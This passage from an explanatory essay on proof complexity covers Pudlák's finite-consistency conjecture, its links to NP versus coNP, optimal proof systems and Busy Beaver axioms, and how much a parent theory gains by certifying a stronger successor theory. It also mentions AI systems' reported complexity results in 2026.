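A proof of the conjecture would settle whether NP = coNP, a famous open problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The question of whether a propositional formula is a tautology is in coNP, because an assignment of truth values that makes the formula false certifies a "no". As Khaniki (2019) notes in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, NP = coNP exactly if some proof system gives every tautology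 a proof of polynomial length.

Suppose NP = coNP. A contradiction in S certifies that Con_S(N) is false, so true statements Con_S(N) would also have certificates of polynomial length. Pudlák builds a theory U whose axioms are the sentences with valid certificates, padded with dummy symbols so that a program can recognise an axiom quickly. U simulates every consistent theory, including U + Con(U), so the conjecture fails for U. A proof of the conjecture for all theories would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. This argument does not extend to a proof for PA alone, because U need not be PA.

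AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but not this one. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November, and *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) listed the questions that link proof lengths to NP and coNP as open on 5 December. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists had regarded it as a warm-up since the late 1970s, as Aaronson recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), but it concerns the size of circuits that add and multiply, not the length of proofs.

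Another result shows the risk of relying on such conjectures. Pudlák's survey lists the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that testing whether a propositional formula can be true takes exponential time, among the hypotheses that complexity theorists use almost like axioms. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The refutation leaves open whether polynomial time is enough, so it does not decide Pudlák's conjecture.

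The agents cannot settle the conjecture for their own theory. Monroe recalls a folklore argument that a consistent T cannot prove that it fails to simulate a given extension. An inconsistent theory has short proofs of everything, so the claim that some sentences lack short proofs in T implies Con(T). *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* shows that T + Con(T) could not confirm a success either. Even if someone found a sequence of short proofs in T, one for each N, of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T), T + Con(T) could not prove in general that they are such proofs. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, because it can prove that the Π1 theorems of T are true.

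One fixed theory might be able to certify every other consistent theory with proofs of polynomial length. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that such a theory exists exactly if there is an optimal propositional proof system, one whose proofs of tautologies are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Whether an optimal system exists is an open problem. If one does, a designer could in principle give the parent the fixed theory, and the parent could then certify any consistent S.

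Monroe reduces this question to a family of axioms about Busy Beaver numbers. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with k states can take. No optimal proof system exists if and only if every sound theory T fails, for all large enough k, to simulate S¹₂ with exponentiation and the exact value of BB(k) as added axioms. This is because a program can search for a contradiction in any given theory. If the program has k states and has not halted after BB(k) steps, it never will, so the theory's consistency can be proved from the value of BB(k). An axiom that gives BB(k) for large k is therefore at least as hard to certify as any other true axiom that T cannot simulate.

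### Cheap trust and small gains

A designer who finds a theory S that the parent can certify cheaply should ask how much shorter its proofs are. Suppose T simulates S, so that T proves Con_S(N) in p(N) symbols for some polynomial p. Suppose also that S proves a claim φ in N symbols, and that a check of at most M symbols would expose φ if it were false. T can then prove φ by itself:

1. T confirms that the proof of φ in S exists. This takes a number of symbols polynomial in N.
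2. T proves that if φ were false, S would refute it in M symbols and so contain a contradiction of about N + M symbols.
3. T proves Con_S(N + M) in p(N + M) symbols and concludes φ.

The proof in T is at most polynomially longer than N + M. So S can shorten proofs of such claims by more than any polynomial only if certifying S in T takes a long proof.

A polynomial gain can still be large. If p(N) is N² and M is small, a claim that S proves in a million symbols may need a proof a million times as long in T. The parent also proves Con_S(N + M) only once, however many claims the successor goes on to prove.

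The converse holds if S has polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency. Suppose S shortens proofs of efficiently refutable claims by at most a polynomial. Con_S(N) is such a claim, with M polynomial in N, because a contradiction of N symbols would refute it. S proves Con_S(N) in polynomial length, so T does too, and therefore T simulates S. The condition holds for every theory on the consistency chain, but it can fail for theories with infinitely many separate axioms.

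For S = T + Con(T), *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* gives a sharper version in terms of tautologies. It covers theories T that consist of S¹₂ and one true axiom of the form "for all x, a quick check of x succeeds". Such a T simulates T + Con(T) exactly if its proofs that formulas are tautologies are at most polynomially longer than those in T + Con(T). If Pudlák's conjecture holds for such a T, then losing Con(T) lengthens the proofs that some formulas are tautologies by more than any polynomial. PA does not have the required form, so this version does not apply directly to the theories on the consistency chain.

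The polynomial limit applies only to claims with a bounded check. PA + Con*(PA) proves Con*(PA) in one line because it is an axiom, while PA cannot prove it. But a parent that reasons in PA and approves a capped successor with this stronger theory can trust Con*(PA) only to rule out violations that can be checked within M symbols, and PA can prove that bounded claim by itself in polynomial length.
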